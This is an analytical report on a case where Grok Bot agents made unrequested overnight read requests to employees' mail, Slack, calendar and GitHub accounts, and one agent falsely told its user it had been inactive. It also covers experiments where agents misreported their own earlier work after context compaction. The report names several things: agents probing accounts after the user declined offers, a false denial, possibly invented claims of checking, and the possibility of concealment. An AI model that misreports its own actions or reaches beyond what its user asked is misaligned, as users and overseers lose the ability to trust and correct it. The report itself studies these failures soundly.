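# Grok Bot's false denial of overnight activity on connected accounts

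## How Grok Bot works in a user's accounts, and what a gateway records

Grok Bot is a service from xAI, the maker of the Grok language models, that gives each subscriber one or more always-on AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can search a mailbox or edit a file and use the result to choose its next step. According to Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), a French summary of reporting by Ars Technica, the security company NewCore reported in November 2026 that Grok Bot agents had sent 31 requests to two employees' accounts without anyone asking for them. NewCore also reported that one agent denied any overnight activity when its user asked. The reliability of such a denial depends largely on what the agent could have consulted before making it.

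### The service and its cloud computer

xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and its own pages use the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. It launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026. The launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), opened the service to subscribers on one Grok plan and two Cursor plans, with a waitlist for large companies. Cursor is an AI coding startup that SpaceX was then in the process of buying, and it was Cursor that was developing the product, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Its name still turns up everywhere in the documentation, because Cursor's servers run the agents. The product page, SpaceXAI's *Meet Grok Bot*, now lists the service as out of beta.

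A subscriber can create several bots, each with a name, a job and a running conversation. They all work on one virtual machine in Cursor's cloud, which has a browser, a command line and a disk. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* describes the desktop and phone apps as "thin clients", meaning that users chat and approve actions in them while the work runs elsewhere. Closing the laptop therefore doesn't stop the bots. Some of the requests NewCore reported came while an employee's laptop was closed, and the laptop need not have been involved in them.

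The model doing the work isn't necessarily Grok. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security* explains that the service picks a model for each request, that customers can't choose it, and that usage isn't broken down by model. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported on 7 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would be among the models used. An outsider who reads a false statement from a Grok Bot agent therefore can't tell which company's model wrote it, and should be slow to treat it as evidence about Grok in particular.

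### Connecting an account

To connect Gmail, for example, a user adds it from a list, presses Authorize and logs in to Google in the browser, as Cursor's *Connect plugins* describes. Google then issues an OAuth token, a revocable key that lets another program use the account without the password. Cursor keeps the token on its servers and never passes it to the model, which can only send requests to those servers and receives only what they return. All of the user's bots share the connection, so a bot created to file expenses can reach the same mailbox as the bot that sorts the mail.

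When a bot uses the token, it acts as the user. Apart from some connectors that a team manages centrally, a bot has no identity or credentials of its own. SpaceXAI presents this as a safeguard, saying that a bot can never reach more than its owner can and that every action traces back to a named person. Both claims are true, but the named person is the employee, even when the bot acted while the employee was asleep. A record that shows only whose account was active can't settle whether the person or the bot was using it.

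### One turn, step by step

An agent works in turns. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), which summarises NewCore's own post, describes a turn as a cycle in which the agent processes its context, decides on an action and uses connected tools under the user's identity. Suppose a user asks a bot whether Thursday afternoon is free. Roughly, this happens:

1. The app sends the question to Cursor's servers. They assemble the context, which is all the text the model will have before it: the question, recent conversation, notes from earlier work and a list of available tools.
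2. The servers send the context to a model. All the model can do is produce text, so its "decision" takes the form either of a reply to the user or of a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and gives it inputs. Here the model writes a call to the calendar tool for Thursday's events.
3. A separate review model, which xAI calls Auto Review, checks the proposed call. It can let the call run, require the user's approval or refuse it.
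4. Cursor's servers use the stored token to send the request to the calendar service.
5. The calendar service returns the events, or an error. The servers add that result to the context and run the model again. It may write another tool call, or it may write the answer, which ends the turn.

None of this changes the model itself. If it can report a minute later that it read the calendar, that is because the text of the call and its result are still in its context. If the platform leaves that text out of a later turn, the model has nothing to report from unless another tool call retrieves the information.

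The calls to outside services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that lets any agent use any compatible tool. A client on the agent's side connects to a tool server, which defines what the agent can access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that MCP does not settle who owns an agent's identity or track how the agent uses its privileges over time, and that it relies on existing methods such as OAuth for access. Any history of what an agent did must therefore be kept elsewhere in the chain.

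### Turns that start without the user

The launch post advertised unprompted work, promising bots that would become "more proactive" over time. Three weeks later, SpaceXAI's design post *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) explained that a user's message, a schedule, an event or another bot can set a bot to work. The designers expected that "more work may begin without the user being present at all."

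A background turn runs through the same loop as the calendar example, except that the platform's servers start it and the context contains a standing instruction instead of a new question from the user.

The documented form of a standing instruction is a routine, which the user defines ("every weekday at 8:00, post a list of at-risk customers") and can later pause, edit or delete. Routines can run as often as every 30 minutes, or start when a message arrives in a Slack channel. SpaceXAI says the transcript shows what ran, so a user can inspect it the next morning.

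In an automatic check-in, the platform wakes the bot to look for something to do, without a task defined by the user. According to Ubergizmo, the documentation and a changelog briefly mention check-ins and background wakes but don't state that they reach into connected apps, and a check-in leaves no record in the chat interface or the chat history. A message during setup does tell the user that the bot keeps working while they are away and that it interacts with connected apps, but the message soon scrolls off the screen, and the user doesn't have to agree to anything. A careful reader could have combined the two disclosures and guessed that the bot might open the mailbox at night on its own initiative, but that seems a lot to expect.

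The missing record is odd because the design post describes a transcript with conversation and system events on one timeline. But the same designers also worried about showing too much. They found that making the bot's computer more prominent encouraged people to supervise it more, so they moved it into a side panel.

### Reading, writing and permission

A read request returns data without changing anything in the account, while a write request sends, edits or deletes something. Ubergizmo reports that Grok Bot asks for permission before it writes data or modifies an app directly, but does its check-ins without asking.

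xAI's own guidance leans the same way. In SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the actions for which users should set explicit limits are things like sending messages, spending money, deleting data and changing permissions, and the advice for a cautious start is to begin with read-only tasks. Auto Review is on by default and checks every action, but most actions run without a question to the user. When one does need approval, the chat shows a card with the proposed operation and its inputs, and the user can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or deny it.

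An unanswered card waits indefinitely if the work began with a chat message. If background work raised it, the card expires after 30 minutes and the bot doesn't act. So a write that the bot proposes at three in the morning will usually lapse before anyone wakes up, whereas a read that Auto Review approves needs no card and goes ahead. This is a sensible way to protect an account's contents from damage, but it does much less for confidentiality, since a successful read copies the user's mail or calendar into the context and sends it to whichever company runs the model.

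A user could in principle close the gap by writing an "Ask first" rule about reading email. Auto Review accepts up to 20 such rules in plain words, and SpaceXAI says they always stop a matching action, so the rule should produce a card each time. (That guidance dates from 23 November 2026, after NewCore had published, and the product may have behaved differently earlier in the month.) But a user wouldn't think to write such a rule without knowing about the night-time reading.

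### Where a turn can leave a trace

The **chat history** that the user scrolls through includes tool activity, use of the cloud computer and approval requests alongside ordinary messages, according to Cursor's user guide, *Work with Grok Bot*. Cursor stores conversations outside the cloud computer, so they survive a full reset of that machine. The history is a fairly good record of what the bot did in ordinary turns and routines, but it is blank for check-ins if Ubergizmo's account is right.

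A bot's **saved memory** is less detailed. It holds preferences, important facts and summaries of past work, so that the bot can keep up a role without rereading every old message. Cursor warns users not to treat memory as an authoritative source, and advises them to back up any safety limit with approvals and Auto Review rules.

Each bot has its own memory, but all the bots on an account share the same tools. SpaceXAI designed it this way so that a legal bot and a finance bot would each keep the history relevant to its own work. An account can hold roughly 50 bots. A bot can therefore truthfully report finding nothing about the mailbox in its memory, even if another bot on the account read that mailbox an hour before. It could message the other bot to ask, but it would only get that bot's description of itself.

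Only the **context** shapes the answer directly, and it lasts only as long as the platform keeps supplying it. Chat history, memory and logs can inform what the model writes only if the servers put them into the context or a tool call fetches them.

xAI offers two kinds of **server-side logs**, but only to customers on the Enterprise plan, so a small firm on the self-serve Teams plan gets neither. Audit Logs cover administrative and security events, such as creating a bot, authenticating a connection or changing a routine. Action Recording covers what bots do. It is off by default, and when a company turns it on, Cursor keeps the entries for 90 days in an internal store.

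xAI and Cursor document that a bot can remember its conversations, use its saved memory, open files on the cloud computer and query the connected accounts. They describe the logs as material for administrators, who view Audit Logs in a dashboard and can export events from both kinds of log to their own security systems. A bot would be unlikely to find signs of overnight activity in the cloud computer's files, because calls to remote services go out from Cursor's servers and may leave nothing on that computer's disk.

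### The gateway, and the company that sells it

A gateway is a service that sits between an agent and the accounts it uses and passes requests along. Grok Bot can work with one because it accepts tool servers from outside xAI's own list. *Connect to Grok Bot* (2026), a help page from the software company Quentn, describes how to add such a server: the user types a short command with the server's web address, confirms it and authorises the connection. A company can therefore give the bot the address of a gateway, which then forwards each call to Gmail or Slack.

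Another vendor, hoop.dev, describes a gateway that does more than forward requests in *putting access controls around cursor audit trails for ai coding agents*. The gateway holds the credentials, records every request and response, and applies approval rules to requests that match a pattern. When a request matches, the gateway logs it, alerts the account's owner, and holds the request. If the owner approves, the gateway forwards the request to the service and returns the data. If nobody answers in time, the request expires and the agent gets no data.

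An expired request still has its line in the log. It was a request, in other words, without ever becoming an access, and a count of 31 requests is not by itself a count of 31 successful looks into somebody's accounts. What the log does have going for it is that it comes from the traffic. The entry appears whether or not the chat shows the turn, and whatever the model later writes about it. (Traffic that takes another route, such as a bot opening a website in its cloud browser, can bypass a gateway altogether.)

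NewCore sells a managed gateway of this kind. Crestvale Newsroom, a daily podcast, reported that NewCore had raised $66 million to rebuild corporate identity systems around AI agents, on the idea that companies should treat an agent like an employee, with its own permissions and life cycle. oracore.dev's *NewCore turns AI agents into managed identities* similarly describes the product as a way to grant, review and revoke an agent's access. Grok Bot borrows its owner's identity, which is close to the opposite of what NewCore recommends.

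The finding is therefore very good advertising for NewCore, which also supplied the gateway, the employees and the logs. That is a reason to be careful with NewCore's framing, such as the word "unapproved" for activity that xAI had at least partly announced. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the requests took place, because Cursor's servers would have sent them and xAI is well placed to contradict the count if it is wrong.

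## What NewCore logged, what the agent answered and how xAI replied

NewCore published the case in a blog post by Ido Hoorvitch, one of its security researchers. Hoorvitch objected to the false denial, but according to Ubergizmo's summary of the post, the larger complaint is that Grok Bot was working as xAI had designed it, so there was no vulnerability in the usual sense to patch.

### Five days of requests

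Two NewCore employees had each connected a Grok Bot agent to their work accounts through the company's gateway. Over five days, the gateway logged 31 requests that neither employee had asked for. The requests went to calendars, email, Slack and GitHub, according to *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. All were read requests, so even a successful one would not have changed anything in the accounts.

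None of the requests succeeded. The gateway held each one for three minutes so that someone could approve it, but nobody did, and it expired without returning any data to the bot.

NewCore reported the matter to Grok Bot support on 4 November. If it had finished its five days of logging by then, the logging began no later than 31 October, and perhaps much earlier. The dates matter for judging what xAI had told its users at the time, because its most explicit announcement of unprompted work came in November.

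The count of 31 requests in five days is not a reliable measure of the product's normal rate, because the gateway could have raised or lowered it. An agent may retry a request that times out, so some of the 31 could be repeats. But an agent that receives a list of new emails often makes further requests to open a few of them, and these two bots never got that far.

### Four refusals, a promise and a denial

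The denial came from the second of the two bots. It had offered four times to take on jobs that it would repeat on a schedule. Its user declined each time, and the bot promised to stop offering. About 15 hours later, it sent requests to every app it had ever been connected to.

The employee then asked the bot whether it had been in the connected accounts. The bot checked twice and said it had done nothing overnight.

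One logged request from that night is enough to make the answer false, and the gateway had a whole sweep of them. (The figure of 31 covers both bots and all five days, so only some of those requests can belong to the night in question.)

It's less clear that the bot broke its promise. It had promised to stop offering to do new jobs, and it could keep that promise in the chat while still searching a calendar for them. The user would reasonably have expected the searches to stop too, since there isn't much point in looking for work that the bot has agreed not to propose. But the requests came from turns that the platform's servers started, and nothing the bot wrote in the chat could change when that happened.

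### How much of the answer was false

The agent's answer was false because it claimed there had been no activity at all. The agent could truthfully have said that it hadn't read any data in the accounts overnight, since every request expired, and that it hadn't changed anything. Even "no" is a defensible answer to the employee's question if having "been in" an account means having got into it.

The agent's denial is hard to defend on the grounds that its attempted reads failed. An accurate answer would have said that it had tried and failed. The attempts failed only because NewCore's gateway blocked them. On an ordinary account, where Grok Bot does its check-ins without asking permission, the same reads would presumably have succeeded. An employee who wants to know whether an agent has been in the mailbox would surely want to know that it had tried to get in.

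NewCore does not consider the agent's denial concealment. This is a restrained reading from a company that sells protection against agents and could have told a more dramatic story about a lying one. The Developpez.com headline is less restrained. It says the bots deny "les faits", the phrase French crime reports use when a suspect denies the charges.

NewCore's employees also had a second record to check the answer against, which most users lack. A background check-in leaves nothing in the chat history, so an ordinary user who asked the same question and scrolled back to verify the reply would have found nothing to contradict it.

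### Two things the headlines got wrong

*Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* states in its headline that the bots "accessed" the data in the employees' accounts. Its summary is more careful, with the bots making 31 requests and the background checks having "allowed" unauthorised access. The detailed account of the log shows that every request expired, so no data reached the bots.

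The claim that no employee email was accessed rests on NewCore's word. Actual access would have made a more alarming finding, which is a reason to believe the company's report that there was none. But NewCore sells gateways, so it also benefits from reporting that its gateway blocked all 31 requests.

(The same headline places the bots on the employees' computers, when in fact they ran in Cursor's cloud.)

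The other error is the claim that the bots ignored orders to stop. It appears in the French headline and in Ubergizmo, which writes that Grok Bot "ignores user commands to stop". According to the detailed account, the second employee turned down four offers of recurring work, which is not the same as ordering the agent to stay out of the employee's accounts.

Later in its article, Ubergizmo makes a different and better-supported claim, that users can't stop the check-ins by messaging the bot. If so, an explicit order would have failed too. The headlines describe disobedience, but the evidence points to a missing control. That is arguably worse for xAI, though less interesting as a story about the agent.

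### Support's reply and the new switch

Support answered NewCore on 5 November, the day after the report. It said the requests came from automatic background checks that nobody could turn off.

NewCore soon had two incompatible answers. The agent had reported no activity, while xAI's support, whether people or automated systems, treated the activity as routine. Only support's answer fits the log, and it left customers with few options. A user could presumably have stopped the reads by disconnecting the accounts, but that would also have ended the bot's ordinary work in them.

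On 12 November a switch labelled "proactive messages" appeared in the Cursor dashboard, where administrators manage Grok Bot. Ubergizmo reports that turning it off stops bots from running check-ins on their own. The switch is on by default and team administrators control it, so an employee who objects to the check-ins needs an administrator to turn it off.

The label "proactive messages" is a poor one, because an administrator who sees it in a list of bot capabilities will probably think it controls unsolicited chat messages, which are an annoyance rather than a privacy concern. NewCore complained about requests that produced no message at all. Anyone who left the setting on because they didn't mind occasional suggestions from a bot would also have left the overnight reading on.

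The switch arrived eight days after NewCore's report, but the timing of a larger release makes it uncertain whether the report prompted the change. *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, which the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 published on the morning of 12 November, Beijing time, dates the launch of Grok Bot 1.0 to the early hours of that day, which would be 11 November in the United States. xAI's own announcement, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), is dated 2 November.

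The two dates are hard to reconcile unless xAI released the version in stages or dated the page before most people could see it. If the Chinese report gives the correct public launch date, the switch came out within about a day of a release whose main selling points included proactive bots, and xAI might well have planned it for that release regardless of any complaints. If the earlier date is correct, the switch looks more like a response to complaints, though not necessarily to NewCore's.

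### Whether users had been told

xAI's representatives did not respond to requests for comment, according to Ubergizmo, so the case in the company's defence has to come from what it had already published. There is quite a lot of it. At the launch on 11 August, SpaceXAI advertised agents that "keep working 24/7". On 3 September, SpaceXAI headed its post on the product's design with a reference to "work that starts without a prompt". On the same day, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) described bots "working autonomously around the clock inside the same tools you use". Add the message during setup, and the brief mentions of check-ins in the documentation and changelog, and one can argue that nobody who bought this product should have been surprised to find it awake at night.

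The argument is somewhat persuasive as an objection to the word "unapproved", because the employees had connected these accounts themselves, to a service whose main selling point was that it keeps working when its user stops.

But most of these passages are about work the user has handed over. In the launch post, a person messages a bot "like a colleague" to give it a job, and the bot comes back only when it needs approval. The enterprise post also begins with the user delegating "real tasks", which the bot then completes. Someone who reads that a bot works around the clock will naturally picture it finishing yesterday's assignment, not going through Slack at night to look for a new one.

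The design post goes further and describes work done without a prompt. But it is an essay about interface design, so it is not an obvious place to look for the terms on which an agent reads a user's email.

The setup message was the notice users were most likely to see, but according to Ubergizmo, it didn't make clear that the system would start background turns by itself and use connected accounts during them. A user who didn't also read the documentation couldn't have known to expect the background activity that NewCore found.

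The clearest wording came with version 1.0, when SpaceXSI wrote that bots now "take on work without being asked". If NewCore had finished logging by the time it went to support, this came too late to warn the two employees before the logging began, whichever launch date is right.

The body of the announcement describes bots that "recognize work that needs to be done and offer to take it on", follow up on unfinished tasks and anticipate what a team will need. It doesn't spell out what the bots look at to do this. For an unfinished task, it could just be the bot's own conversation with the user, but for a team's future needs it's probably the team's email, calendars and messages. A reader would expect an offer and the chance to refuse it. The second employee got offers and refused them, but the requests came anyway, because refusing an offer has no effect on the search that might produce the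 next one.

Until the switch arrived, users also had no way to decline the overnight checks and keep their accounts connected. Notice alone would not have changed that, even if xAI had explained the checks in full on a screen that every user had to read.

If anything, the argument makes the denial harder to excuse. The more openly xAI had announced that its bots check connected apps at night, the less reason one of them had to tell a user that it hadn't done so.

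### What can be established from two bots

The case rests on one vendor's account of two bots at its own office, and different parts of that account have quite different support.

The best-supported claim is that the background checks exist. Support confirmed this and explained that they were automatic. NewCore made that confirmation public, so it isn't fully independent evidence. The dashboard switch that stops bots from checking in on their own is independent evidence, because any team administrator can find it. xAI would have had no need to build it if bots weren't doing so.

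NewCore's log is the only source for the 31 requests. Support's reply makes them much more believable because it describes the mechanism that would produce them, but it doesn't confirm the number, the times or the apps. xAI had not publicly disputed any of these details when Ubergizmo published its report on 23 November. Since xAI wasn't answering the press, its silence is only weak evidence that the log is accurate.

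NewCore's report is the only source for the conversation with the second bot. Support's reply shows that the answer "nothing overnight" was a bad guess about how the product works in general, but it can't show that the agent gave that answer or exactly what it checked first.

One exchange also can't show how often the bot falsely denies its activity. Ubergizmo presents denial as the product's usual behaviour, writing that the bot "states it took no action when questioned". That may be so, but a security company has strong reason to report an agent getting its own history wrong and very little reason to report correct answers. SpaceXAI already counted thousands of customer organisations by early September, so even a fairly rare error would have turned up somewhere by November.

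The experiment would be easy to repeat. A team would need to connect a few bots through a gateway that logs requests, leave the "proactive messages" switch on, give the bots nothing to do overnight, and ask each one in the morning what it had been doing. Letting the requests succeed on some of the accounts, with dummy data in them, would also be useful, since the requests from NewCore's bots all failed and an agent might answer differently after a night in which it had read something.

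## Why the agent could check twice and still be wrong

According to Le Fil IA, the second employee's bot checked twice before writing that it had been "inactive" during the night from Thursday to Friday. The overnight requests reportedly appeared neither in the chat history nor in the records the bot consulted, so it could have made both checks thoroughly and still found nothing. If so, its mistake was to conclude from the lack of records that it had done nothing that night.

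### From an empty search to a false statement

Published reports don't identify which records the bot searched. Check-ins don't appear in the chat history, so they may also be missing from the summaries in saved memory, and they may leave no trace in the cloud computer's files. Checking the connected accounts wouldn't have helped, because a mailbox doesn't normally list who has looked at it. In this case, the requests never got past NewCore's gateway, so the email service and Slack had nothing to record.

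This search is an ordinary tool call that may return an empty list. The agent gets the same empty list whether nothing happened overnight or the platform didn't save the activity.

The bot could truthfully have said that it found no record of overnight activity. To conclude that it had done nothing, it also had to assume that any activity would have left an entry in the place it searched. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, under which whatever isn't in the database is treated as false. The assumption works for an airline's reservations, because a passenger with no entry has no seat, but not for a diary, because its owner can eat lunch without writing it down.

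Grok Bot's premise that a blank transcript meant no overnight activity was wrong but understandable. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* tells users that the transcript "shows tool activity", with no exception there for background turns. In its launch post, xAI also promises bots that "remember conversations". A person who had read both would probably make the same assumption, and a model might too.

The transcript records one kind of unprompted work, scheduled routines, so a blank transcript was good evidence that no routine had run. But there was little reason to suspect a routine, because the user had turned down all four offers of one. In Le Fil IA's French version of the exchange, the bot had replied that it wouldn't set up the job and would stop proposing recurring checks. It may have inferred from the user's refusal that no recurring job existed and therefore nothing had run overnight. That inference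 would be wrong, because check-ins don't need a recurring job, but it would explain the bot's confidence.

### How far an empty record should move the odds

Suppose an agent has no idea whether it sent requests overnight, so it puts the chance at 50% before searching the record. Out of 2,000 such mornings, 1,000 follow a night with requests. Assume also that the record never contains invented entries, so a search after a night without requests always finds nothing.

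If the record never captures background turns, the search finds nothing on all 2,000 mornings, including the 1,000 that followed a night when requests went out. After the search, the chance that requests went out is therefore still 50%, the same as before the agent looked.

Now suppose the record captures the activity on 90% of the nights when there was some. It misses 100 of the 1,000 nights with requests, so the agent gets an empty result on 1,100 mornings, and 100 of those followed a night with requests. The chance falls to about 9%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *c* is the share of active nights that the record captures, the probability after an empty result is

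*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)].

Rereading the same record leaves the figure at 9%, because the same 100 nights are still missing from it. A second record of equal quality, with gaps unrelated to the first's, would include 90 of those nights. Both searches would then come up empty on 1,010 mornings, and 10 of those mornings, or about 1%, would follow nights with requests.

How much a second check adds depends on whether it uses an independent source. Searching the chat history again adds nothing, because anything missing the first time will still be missing. Searching memory instead isn't much better if the platform writes the memory from the chat, since anything absent from the chat will also be absent from memory.

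The example also assumes that the agent knows how good its records are, which is probably the least realistic part. Suppose it thinks its records are equally likely to capture 90% of active nights or to leave out background turns altogether. An empty result then lowers the probability that the night was active from 50% to about 35%. If the same doubt applies to a second record, finding that empty too lowers the probability only to about 34%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the platform doesn't record such turns anywhere the agent can look. Searching those places further can't remove that risk, but finding out how the product works would help.

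Even odds were arguably also too low a starting point. xAI had advertised bots that work unprompted, and people don't often ask whether somebody was in their mailbox last night unless something has made them wonder. With a starting probability of 90%, an empty result from the good record (the one that captures 90%) still leaves a 47% chance that requests went out.

NewCore knew from the gateway log that requests had gone out, so it could treat the empty search as evidence about the records rather than about the activity. A record that captures 90% of active nights would miss that night 10% of the time, while one that omits background turns would miss it every time. If the bot really searched, its empty result favours a record that omits background turns by ten to one.

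### A missing record

The simplest explanation of the denial is that the bot searched properly but the platform gave it no access to the overnight turns. If so, its tool calls would show real searches with empty results, and the context it answered from would contain no trace of the requests. The error should also be common and predictable, with other bots denying their check-ins but reporting their routines correctly.

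The published facts fit this explanation well. Ubergizmo reports that check-ins leave no record in the chat, and support confirmed that the checks happen. A developer could also easily make an agent lose this kind of information by accident. OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw v2026.2.9*, release notes on an apparently unofficial site about another always-on agent, describes a bug in that agent's compaction, the step that shortens a long context so that work can continue. Compaction was dropping system events and the triggers of scheduled jobs, so the agent could wake up for a job with no information about why. The site is a weak source, but the failure it describes is an ordinary one.

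A missing record explains why the bot found nothing, but it doesn't fully explain why the bot answered with such certainty. That depends partly on the platform's instructions to the model about check-ins. If those instructions mentioned that the servers might wake it at night, the bot ignored a reason for doubt. Otherwise, the false premise came from xAI.

xAI could test whether the missing record caused the false denial by rebuilding the context in which the bot answered, adding a record of the overnight requests, and asking the model the employee's question again. If the bot then reports the requests, the missing record was probably the cause. If it still denies them, something else is causing the denial.

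### An invented search

"I checked" is also a claim about the agent's own actions, and it can be false in the same way as "I was inactive". Language models are trained on many answers that begin with someone saying they checked, and they can produce such an answer without checking. This would be confabulation, a confident false account with no intent to deceive. The Grok chatbot has done this before, as when it gave a plausible reason for its own suspension from X that, according to PC Gamer, it had no way of knowing.

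If the bot invented its search, that morning's tool calls would include no search, or only one that couldn't have answered the question. In a milder version, the bot did search, but got an error message and reported it as no activity.

The transcript displays tool activity, which is some evidence that the bot didn't entirely invent the search. NewCore's employee should have been able to see whether the bot ran anything before it replied, and a security researcher would have had strong reason to point out a check that never happened. But the reports don't describe the tool calls, and "checked twice" could be based only on the bot's own words.

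The gateway log may already give NewCore some evidence of how the bot "checked". If the bot queried the email or Slack accounts, those queries went through the gateway and should be in the log at the time of the conversation. Searches of memory or chat history wouldn't appear there, because they stay inside Cursor's systems.

Running the question many times from the same context could also help show whether the bot invented its answer. An answer read from a record should stay fairly stable, whereas an invented one may change between runs, with different claims about what the bot searched. The test is imperfect because a model can invent the same answer every time.

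Confabulation and a missing record can also occur together, when the model runs a real search, finds nothing, and makes up the explanation that it was inactive.

### A narrow reading of "accessed"

Every request had expired, so the bot could truthfully have answered no if it took the question to be about successful access. This explanation works only if the bot had information about the failed attempts when it replied. If the explanation is right, the bot would have answered differently if asked, for example, whether it had sent any requests, including failed ones.

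The reported wording counts against this explanation, because a bot that sent requests to its user's accounts overnight was not "inactive", even if "accessed" is read narrowly. This is tentative because it depends on the exact word, and Le Fil IA's text is a machine-written French summary of an English article.

"Inactive" could be accurate only if it meant roughly that the bot had no assigned job, but no employee would understand the word that way, and nothing published suggests that the bot did. SpaceXAI's designers gave each bot an avatar that shows whether it is idle, thinking, working, waiting, blocked or done. If the platform counts a bot as idle whenever it has no assigned job, a bot could call itself inactive in roughly that sense.

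### Concealment

The bot might also have had information about the requests and withheld it. The user had refused its offers four times and it had promised to stop making them, so a model that training has pushed towards pleasing its users might leave out something unwelcome.

If the bot was concealing its overnight activity, its context would have contained some trace of that activity when it answered, or it could have retrieved one but deliberately searched elsewhere. It would also be more likely to deny activity that its user had objected to than activity its user would welcome, even with equally good records of both.

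No published evidence shows that the bot had the information, and NewCore doesn't allege concealment. A missing record would produce the same denial without any motive, so concealment requires an extra assumption that nobody has supported. Concealment is still possible, since nobody has published the bot's context, and it would repeat the bot's mistake to infer from the lack of reports that the context contained nothing incriminating.

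The most useful evidence would be the full context behind the answer, including any reasoning the model wrote before replying, if the platform kept it. The contexts of the background turns would also help by showing whether the platform told the bot to save what it found, and where. Cursor's servers assembled all of this, so xAI is in the best position to settle the matter. Enterprise customers could get some of this evidence through xAI's opt-in export of prompts, responses, and the arguments and results of certain tool calls, but the export wouldn't necessarily include everything the platform gave the model.

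On the facts available, a missing record best explains the empty search. The bot's certainty looks like an unjustified inference from that search or a confabulation. The narrow reading fits the quoted answer badly.

### Whether the bot lied

On a standard philosophical definition, a person lies by saying something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive so that the definition covers bald-faced lies, such as one told by a witness whom nobody in court will believe, but they still require the speaker to believe the statement is false.

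People disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or intentions in the full sense, but we can still apply the definition of lying in a modest way by asking whether the model had information that contradicted its answer and whether that information influenced what it wrote. If the overnight requests weren't in the context and the bot couldn't retrieve them, its answer wasn't a lie, even if we grant that models have beliefs.

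The denial might have been an honest error, a false statement that the speaker accepts on reasonable grounds. The bot had some grounds if it searched a transcript that xAI describes as showing tool activity and found it empty. If it made up the search, it had no grounds, and the denial was a confabulation, though neither kind of error involves an attempt to deceive. One reply can contain both. "I was inactive" could be an honest error if the searches were real, while "I checked the logs" would be a confabulation if the bot had checked something else.

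A true statement can still deceive by concealing something. If the bot had known about the expired requests and replied only that it hadn't read any email, it would have told the truth but misled the employee.

"Denial" is a better word than "lie" for what happened. Ubergizmo writes that the bot "denies" its actions, which means only that it said they didn't occur, though in everyday use the word can suggest guilt, particularly in a headline. "False denial" is accurate under every explanation except one in which the bot's statement was true when read narrowly, while "lie" is accurate under only some versions of one explanation.

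### Whether the cause matters to the user

An employee might reasonably find this explanation beside the point, because a false denial does the same damage whether the agent confabulated or lied. They asked a plain question about their own mailbox and got a confident, false answer. If they believed it, they stopped looking, left the accounts connected and perhaps told a colleague that nothing had happened.

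The objection is right about that one answer. xAI can't excuse the reply by showing that the model had no intent to deceive, and a user deciding whether to rely on the model should care about how often such replies are false. An honest error may even be harder to spot than a lie, since a bot that isn't trying to deceive has no reason to avoid follow-up questions.

The cause matters more for fixing the denials and predicting future errors. If the record was missing, xAI can put check-ins in the transcript and tell the model about them, and the denials should become much rarer. This would do little if the bot was concealing the activity, because it already had the information. A missing record would produce false answers about a particular kind of activity, and users could learn to distrust those answers while still relying on the bot about its routines. Concealment would produce false answers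 about the activity users are most likely to object to, which is when they most need true ones.

### What the bot should have said

A well-calibrated speaker is as confident as the evidence allows, so that things they call 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time. With an empty search and no information about whether check-ins leave a record, the bot could have written something like this:

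> I searched our chat and my saved memory and found no activity in your accounts last night. Background checks may not appear in either place, so I can't rule out that I sent requests. Your gateway log would show them.

The agent should have named only the records it had searched. Even if the platform had never given it information about background checks, it could still have named those records and added that it didn't know whether they were complete.

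The makers give similar advice. Cursor tells users to ask for an explicit list of anything a bot couldn't verify and, for consequential work, to have it separate facts it found in source systems from assumptions. *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, a long user guide on Flavio Copes's blog, includes sample instructions that require the bot to end each report with what it could and could not check, and forbid it to guess when a source is unavailable. Both are meant for work products, such as a report on customer accounts or website traffic. An employee asking a casual question about last night is unlikely to specify a format for the answer, so the bot would have to say what it couldn't check without being asked.

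A warning attached to every reply would be no better calibrated, and users would soon skip it. If the bot had been asked whether any scheduled routine had run, it could have searched the transcript, found nothing and answered "no" with some confidence, because the transcript covers routines. But for a question about all activity in the accounts, it needed to say that it didn't know.

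## Experiments on whether models report their own actions truthfully

Most experiments on agents' self-reports compare what an agent wrote with a log of what it did. In nearly all the recent ones, the agent still had the relevant events in its context when it wrote its report, so a missing record can't explain the errors. The few in which the agent had lost part of its history are closest to the Grok Bot case, where an employee asked about overnight turns that the bot apparently couldn't look up.

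### Agents that have lost part of their history

The nearest parallel is an experiment in *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), which grew out of an ordinary failure in a coding session. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, was trying to keep stray line breaks and spaces out of text copied from a terminal window. It found a way to intercept the program's copy function and decided to use it. When the agent's context filled up, the software compacted it. The agent then built a workaround and told its user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

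Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction and reran it from that point many times. The agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs with the full history, but in only 13 of 35 with the software's standard method, in which the model writes a summary of the session.

The researchers could read the model's reasoning, so they could see what the agent believed it had done earlier. Of the 35 summaries, 26 included the unqualified claim that an add-on couldn't intercept the copy function, the opposite of what the agent had concluded. Some agents then repeated the summary's claim as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no public interface existed for the job. A bot could in principle say "I checked" for the same reason, because the model treats a summary as its own memory.

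Another compaction method trims the history by fixed rules and gives the agent a tool for searching what was removed. The errors under this method look even more like the one at NewCore. One agent searched the whole stretch of history in which it had made its decision. The tool returned its old searches and file reads but not the conclusions it had drawn from them, and the agent wrote that it now had "the complete context". Another agent searched an incomplete record, got back a partial result, and took the gap to mean that something it had verified had "never actually been verified".

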